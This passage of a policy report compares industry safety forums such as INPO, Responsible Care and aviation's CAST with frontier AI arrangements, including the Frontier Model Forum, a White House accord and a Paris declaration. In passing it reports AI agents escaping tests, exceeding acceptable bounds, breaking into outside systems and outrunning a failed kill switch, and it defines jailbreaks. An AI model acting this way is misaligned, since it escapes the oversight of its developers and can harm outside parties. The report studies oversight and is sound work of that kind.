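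Secrecy limits how much an alert can contain. A useful warning might have to explain how an agent escaped and what it can do, and that could help a rival copy the model or attack its developer. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend partly on how well it protects sensitive information.

### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still sees the talks as a useful confidence-building measure, according to VOA.

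Past negotiations give Americans another reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing argues that it is behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets, as when China joined the World Trade Organization. In AI talks, China could also argue that American companies are creating the danger, so they should be the ones to slow down.

Others expect less from the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal is for each country to explain which risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. Building on a first agreement is plausible for the incident channel, because officials can improve it after each use. It is less convincing for limits on training,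 because each side's reluctance comes from fear of losing the race, not from a lack of contact.

Talks could also distract from limits on AI, since a government can cite them as proof that it is dealing with the danger. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. As VOA reports it, she is criticizing inaction in Congress, not the talks with China. Trump wants to leave AI where it is, which also suggests that the talks did not displace a limit he would otherwise have sought.

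The ozone agreements began with cooperation on research and soon led to deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, so a modest start on AI does not rule out a deeper agreement. The closest equivalent in the AI dialogue is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to measure a dangerous ability, their governments could base a limit on that measure, which would be more precise than training compute.

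## How industry forums work and what they have achieved

Competing companies can agree on safety rules without waiting for governments. Nuclear operators, chemical companies and airlines have all done so, with very different results.

### Why rivals would police each other

An accident at one company can harm its competitors. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, shares in electric utilities fell across the industry, and American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for about three decades. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King quote a nuclear executive's conclusion about companies licensed to run reactors: "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

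Outsiders often punish a whole industry because they can't tell its careful companies from its careless ones. When the US government could not determine which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to help fund the clean-up. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Insurers then became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public, according to one industry report at the time.

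Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. They took 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and tracked the shares of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1%. It became negligible once the industry set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s.

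The programme mainly reduced the harm that accidents at members' plants did to other companies, and companies outside it benefited as much as those inside. Barnett and King think members did this by sharing more information, for example through plant tours and quick answers after an accident. Sharing information can protect an industry's reputation even if accidents are as common as before. It can also weaken the motive for safety, because companies that no longer fear harm from a rival's accidents have less reason to police that rival.

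Companies may also write their own rules to keep the government from writing stricter ones. Lenox notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

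A company that joins a forum shares its good reputation at once, but safety work costs money every year, so companies are tempted to free-ride. If the forum can't turn careless companies away, they may join to hide their poor records (adverse selection). If it can't check what members do, they may adopt the rules on paper and skip the work (moral hazard). King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), add that membership can help a company after an accident, because the company can claim to have followed accepted practice. Competition law makes free-riding harder to stop because it often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

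### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Poor communication between companies contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse operators recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach their counterparts in Pennsylvania. According to INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, the Three Mile Island accident exposed problems with attitudes to safety as well as with hardware, procedures and training.

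American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants. The team spends roughly two weeks watching control-room crews, maintenance and training, and interviewing the staff. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum, and discuss the problems they find with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive.

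INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to speak openly but prevents the public from checking the results. The chief executives of the member companies see the grades at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know its grade and whose own companies could suffer if it had an accident.

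Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant can cost more to insure.

If a company still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The two bodies also cooperate openly, for example by jointly preparing the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which explains the country's nuclear safety record to other governments.

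INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its criticism alone did not get the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix the plant. In March 1987 the NRC found that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the company's leaders that their recovery plans were inadequate, and its top executives left soon afterwards.

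### How much credit INPO deserves

In the best-known account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Safety certainly improved. A typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. Such shutdowns strain the equipment and usually mean that something has gone wrong.

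But the NRC changed its own methods over the same years. *Near Death*, a presentation by NRC historian Wellock, lists inspectors based permanently at the plants, regular assessments of each operator, a watch list and special teams to diagnose problems. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly produces no electricity to sell.

Separating these causes would require comparing INPO's members with similar companies that had not joined, and there were none. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries, almost all companies typically join such a programme at the same time. INPO's share of the credit cannot be measured reliably, but it is probably substantial, because its evaluators looked closely at everyday management and its grades put personal pressure on chief executives.

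INPO and the NRC can also both miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed it.

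### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators in other countries also faced public alarm about their plants. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with members on both sides of the Cold War. WANO copied INPO's peer reviews but little of the pressure behind them. For its first two decades, operators largely decided how often to invite reviewers, and WANO did not grade their plants.

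In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high cut off the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared it for waves of less than 6 metres, although a 2008 calculation for the company had given a possible height of more than 15 metres. The company belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviewers concentrated on how people ran plants, and tsunami defences were mainly a matter of design.

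WANO's members then agreed to have every plant reviewed at least once every four years, and every new reactor reviewed before it starts up. WANO extended the reviews to emergency planning, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and basic features of a plant's design, and it began to grade plants. In 2012 Japanese operators founded a national body modelled on INPO.

These changes made WANO more like INPO, but no worldwide regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice. WANO has to rely on national regulators, which differ greatly in strength and independence. Its reports are also confidential, so outsiders can see that the rules are stricter but can't easily check whether plants have become safer because of them.

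### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have much better evidence on chemical companies, because many of them stayed out of Responsible Care and the government publishes data on pollution and accidents at individual plants.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched the programme in October 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

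The codes prescribed procedures but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

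King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

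Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to be members. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' progress in cutting emissions, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

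The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before. Non-members accounted for the faster improvement, perhaps, as King and Lenox suggest, because the programme directed public attention towards them.

### The 2013 study of pollution

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox had not fully accounted for why companies join. For example, if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to learn from others, the programme would look less effective than it was. The adjusted comparison also depended on the few plants whose membership changed, and on production figures that were unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

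Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied on instrumental variables, which here are factors that affect pollution only by influencing whether a company joins the Responsible Care programme. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow, a chemical company that has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Responsible Care then costs Dow less to follow, so Dow is more likely to join, and its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no other reason to pollute less, so a later change there can be evidence of the programme's effect.

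Plants whose owners had joined emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically similar plants whose owners had not. Pollution at all the plants fell by an average of 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of average reductions.

The exact figure depends on the method. In the earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Most versions of that analysis found no clear effect on average, and several found that members' air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same company. Both the draft and the published study found that membership did not reduce pollution on average, which is a safer conclusion than any particular increase.

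### The 2013 study of accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents at work that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, but this comparison does not account for differences in the size of the plants and the hazards of their work.

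Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an air pollution law to correct for the reasons companies join. Companies that release certain hazardous pollutants must install control equipment whether or not they belong to Responsible Care, so following the programme's pollution code costs them little extra, which makes them more likely to join. The equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, and should have no direct effect on whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

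One study estimates that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a reduction of 2.99, or 69.3%. When the study instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66, which would still be a cut of about 30% given the members' actual rate of 1.59.

Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than the two-thirds in the larger estimate. The main effects are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The results are also inconsistent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year. In a separate analysis, they estimate 6.70 for accidents that involved chemical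 processes or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, because accidents of all kinds include these.

### Why accidents could fall while pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by each goal's costs and benefits to companies. Safety can improve when senior managers pay more attention to it, and Responsible Care gave them reasons to. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed their counterparts at companies that were falling behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety. Workers had an obvious interest in cooperating, and fewer accidents meant lower insurance and liability costs.

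Cutting pollution usually required new equipment or a redesigned production process. Several of the pollutants on the government's register were unregulated, so a company might gain little by spending money to reduce them. The chemical industry's gentle pressure may have been enough for measures that largely paid for themselves, but not for expensive ones. Downs and colleagues argued similarly that treaties need stronger enforcement when they demand more of their members.

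### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care had long wanted independent checks, and the industry gradually accepted them. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as responding to Lenox's research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain outside certification.

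Two later studies compared members with other companies before and after that change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

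Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected in the second study. The first result is harder to dismiss because plants release pollution every year. One likely reason for that result is that auditors of a management system check whether a company has the right procedures, not whether it has reached a particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals can pass.

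King takes a more favourable view. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have influenced the programme's rules, but the certification studies give little reason to think the new rules made plants cleaner or safer.

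### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is an American forum that includes government agencies as well as airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions. Two airliner crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and a White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, and the industry set up CAST to work towards that goal.

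CAST's experts study past accidents and, increasingly, data from routine flights. If several crews have flown working aircraft into hillsides, for example, the experts look for the errors and missing warnings that these accidents share. They then propose remedies, such as better warning equipment or training, and estimate how many past accidents each could have prevented. CAST chooses the remedies with the greatest expected benefit for their cost, and airlines adopt most of them voluntarily.

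The FAA reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This figure compares the whole industry's record at different times, so it does not isolate CAST's contribution, and the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change the rate considerably. CAST's estimates for individual remedies are more specific, but they depend on experts' judgement of what would have prevented past crashes. As with INPO, almost the whole industry took part, so there is no good comparison group.

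Collecting data on near misses doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of helicopters and commercial aircraft coming close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA had access to the data but had not dealt with the danger.

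### Conditions for a strong forum

Five conditions help to explain why some forums have more influence over their members than others.

| Condition | INPO | WANO | Responsible Care | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong, but varies by country | Strong after Bhopal, though public relations could ease it | Strong, since a crash can frighten passengers away from flying |
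| Few members | A few dozen utilities | More than 100 operators worldwide | 130 to 160 companies in King and Lenox's data | A limited group of companies, associations, unions and agencies |
| Inspection | Regular visits by peers | Regular and graded only since Fukushima | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | None of its own, but the FAA inspects airlines |
| Sanction | Grades before peers, higher premiums, disclosure to the regulator | Mainly peer pressure | Mainly peer pressure, with expulsion possible | None of its own |
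| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | National regulators of uneven strength | Federal agencies, but with gaps in the rules on pollution | The FAA takes part and can make rules |

A shared threat gives companies a reason to cooperate, but if the threat is to their reputation, cooperating may not make the public safer. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen who depend on the same stock of fish. Overfishing hurts the fishermen directly, while pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

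Members of a smaller forum can more easily see what the others are doing. King and Lenox point to this as a difference between INPO and Responsible Care, and add that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities. A utility could therefore explain its mistakes to another without helping a rival take its customers. Companies that compete more directly, as AI developers do, have more to lose by being open.

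Inspectors need knowledge and independence. King and Lenox suggest using "informed outsiders", because companies might otherwise use the penalties against their rivals. INPO's evaluators come from the nuclear industry but not from the plant they are judging, so they have the knowledge and some independence.

Penalties also reassure the companies that follow the rules. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, raises the possibility that most companies will comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too. A careful company has little reason to keep paying for safety if a careless one spends less and has the same reputation.

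A regulator can compel companies to act where a forum cannot, provided its legal powers cover the danger. The NRC could shut down a reactor. By contrast, a chemical company that did nothing about an unregulated pollutant broke no law, so its competitors had no violation to report.

King adds that successful programmes need a way to change their own rules. WANO changed its rules only after three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, although the plant's weakness against a large tsunami had been documented by 2008.

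Researchers have studied too few forums carefully to say whether all five conditions are necessary, or which matters most. The results of certification suggest that inspection achieves little if it leads to no serious penalty. CAST has no inspectors or penalties of its own, but it can probably manage without them because the FAA has both, and because many of CAST's measures help airlines avoid crashes that would also be ruinous for business.

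## Industry forums for frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all American companies, is the only frontier AI industry forum already operating. In the autumn of 2026, developers also signed an accord with the White House and a declaration in Paris, and three of them were planning a standards body. None of these arrangements lets anyone outside a company stop it from training or releasing a model.

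### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections, they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards
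- threats, such as hackers trying to get into a developer's systems and reach its models
- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human direction

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. Under the agreement, Anthropic can share it with OpenAI before criminals discover it, and OpenAI can use it to test and repair its own models, but not to make a more attractive product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security.

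In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the exchange had helped the Forum write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't name any or say how many there were.

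Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum and what kinds of information the agreement covers, but not how much each member contributes or withholds. A company that had shared nothing for a year would look the same to them as the most active member. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, but the Forum could still publish the number of warnings and how long members took to act on them.

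The three categories also don't clearly cover accidents inside a developer, such as an agent escaping from a test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's news, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does, and warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor also obliges them to tell a regulator.

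### Copying by Chinese developers

In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which cites Bloomberg. Preventing this copying could improve safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But cheap copies also take customers from the three companies, so their cooperation against copying is weak evidence that they would share information when doing so reduced their sales.

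It also makes the Forum harder to open to Chinese developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and to be more open about what the models can do. These promises resemble those of Western developers, but the two groups don't share warnings under the Forum's agreement, which covers only its members. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with other frontier developers, but didn't name any.

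### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
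2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they reveal.

Suppose an agent in training breaks into another company's server and the monitoring software misses it. The internal team should find out why. If it doesn't, the auditor should notice, and the committee should then make the managers fix the software. But the accord doesn't require the committee to stop the training or tell anyone outside the company.

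Mondaq's analysis of the accord lists other gaps. The accord has no penalty for violations and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, set a testing method or require companies to publish the results. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, agree on an easy test and keep the report secret.

The accord may still have some legal force because its promises are public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks them. That would be easiest if a company never appointed an auditor. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because nobody has defined the word. Cato also notes that the accord doesn't bind new developers that never signed it.

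The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the accord could itself become a forum. They also accepted that turning the four layers into law may make sense.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

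Under the proposal, developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The process would be voluntary at first. Once it had been shown to work, it would become mandatory for releasing any frontier model in the United States.

That last step needs the government, which has not agreed to it. A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without federal oversight. Stan reports that their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could fill one of the accord's gaps by giving the companies a common definition of a qualified auditor.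 But the companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that breaks its rules, and the Authority is not known to have started work.

The plan copies FINRA's funding without the legal power behind it. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, because testing needs expensive computers and scarce experts. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the conflict of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than industry. The Council would go further and fund standards-writing entirely from outside the industry, while companies paid for shared testing tools.

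### The Paris call

The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 covers more than the accord does. Its signatories promise common evaluation methods and early warnings, as well as a public collection of test results that are safe to publish. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

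Many of these promises leave room for interpretation. In the text published by Government.nl, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so two of them could test the same model, find the same danger and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. The signatories also agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

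The published versions also differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's version lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan names those three among the countries whose leaders attended the meeting but not among the signatories, so the Dutch list may wrongly include countries that only attended.

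The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China. Only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are involved in all four arrangements:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Paris call | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
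| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere, Mistral AI and other Paris signatories | No | No | Yes | No |

No Chinese developer is in any of them.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Fladgate summarises it, he asked the industry to improve model capabilities more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, the harm that swarms of rogue agents could do, and AI systems that had begun to help build their own successors. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to developers, leading developers to coordinate on safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to cooperate. AI company employees addressed the same theme in the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

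The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, according to The Straits Times.

Developers could avoid a race to the bottom by slowing down together, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Suppose three companies agree to delay their next models by six months. Their customers wait longer for a better product, and none of the three has to worry that another will release one in that time. Even if the companies are sincerely worried about safety, their agreement has the same effect as a cartel that limits output.

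Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. The table follows the distinctions in Mondaq's analysis of antitrust law.

| Cooperation between developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks, signs of an attack and defences | Low, if companies leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Testing models jointly | Probably low, but it depends on the details |
| Setting technical standards | Higher if the standards shut out smaller competitors |
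| Agreeing on release dates, spending on training or the pace of development | Highest |

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that asking for both regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He said he objected only to who gets to write the safety rules, not to having them. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later.

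The Justice Department has been more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. It can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. This would help careful companies but wouldn't protect them completely, since private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

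Jonathan Kanter, who previously led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies can build safe products without coordinating, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. He is probably right about sharing jailbreaks. His argument is weaker on the pace of development, because a company that slows down alone may fear losing customers to a faster rival. A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer to slow down, since the companies would not be agreeing among themselves. But President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so such an order seems unlikely in the United States for now.

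The Standards Authority might slow releases indirectly. If every member had to allow 30 days for testing, a company that tested properly would fall less far behind its rivals. This delay would probably be easier to defend in court than an agreed release date, because it would be a by-product of the testing. The delay would not reduce dangers that arise during training.

### Could an AI forum do what INPO did?

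INPO, the forum of American nuclear operators, had the advantages of few members and a shared fate, since an accident at one would hurt them all. AI developers have these advantages in part, but they mostly lack INPO's regular inspections, real penalties and backing from a regulator.

An accident at one developer can already hurt the others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Five months later the government announced plans for compulsory safety rules covering every frontier AI company that operates in Australia (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). However, AI developers depend less on one another's safety than nuclear operators do. A business that no longer trusts OpenAI's agents can buy Anthropic's, so one company's accident may benefit its competitors. After a catastrophe, though, governments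 would probably restrict the whole industry. Nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, but AI developers would have to accept strict inspection before an accident on that scale, and some of their leaders don't believe one is coming.

The small number of leading developers should also help. But they compete directly, and a full account of how an agent escaped might reveal how its developer trained it. The Forum's limits on how members may use information reduce this problem, but it would be hard to prove that a rival's engineers had learned nothing else from a report. A new company or a Chinese one could also reach the frontier without joining the Forum, whereas every company that ran an American reactor belonged to INPO.

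Inspection would be the biggest change for the Forum, which has not announced any for its members. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has proposed that competitors test each other's models before release, which comes close to INPO's peer reviews. Amodei's permanent evaluators would see more than INPO's visiting teams do. The Council on Foreign Relations objects that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate can go out of date as soon as a model changes. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be an unusually attractive target for spies.

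These problems make it hard to certify that a model is safe. But INPO's teams spend much of their time examining how people run a plant, and inspectors could do something similar at an AI developer today. For example, they could ask a company to demonstrate its kill switch, even if they don't know how to measure whether a model is deceptive. On 20 September 2026, an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate.

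Penalties are harder to reproduce. An AI forum could start grading its members fairly soon, as INPO does, and chief executives who compete for the same researchers might care a great deal about a bad grade, but they might also withdraw from the forum. A nuclear operator that defied INPO still had to answer to its insurer and the federal regulator, while an AI developer that left a voluntary forum would lose little besides some shared information and some reputation. The Standards Authority could make leaving more damaging if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that its auditors had not approved.

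A regulator could raise it much further, but the accord gives no agency the role that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plays for INPO. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so a forum could report one that didn't, but developers write these policies themselves and can make them undemanding. The federal government can also act without a regulator, and Cato notes that it has used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But nobody has set out when the government would use such powers, so a forum couldn't tell a careless member what would happen after a refusal to improve.

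Other countries could apply some of the missing pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is developing good practice with the industry, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements. Australia intends to give a new regulator the power to impose "significant penalties", but it has not yet published a draft law or said when the rules would start. A developer that found the rules too strict could also choose not to serve Australian customers.

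## Safety culture and the evidence that it prevents accidents

Between visits from INPO's evaluators, safety at an American nuclear plant depends largely on the habits of the people who work there. Investigators often blame those habits after an accident, but it is much harder to show that good habits prevent accidents.

### From a definition to habits

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster but did not define it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) later defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety "an overriding priority" and give each safety issue the attention it deserves.

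Outsiders can't see attitudes, and the group expected every company to reply that "this is what we do already". The group therefore described practices that a visitor could check. The table covers four of them.

| Habit | What the advisory group wanted | What a visitor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting without blame | Staff report their own errors, and managers treat them mainly as lessons | Someone who recently reported a mistake and did not suffer for it |
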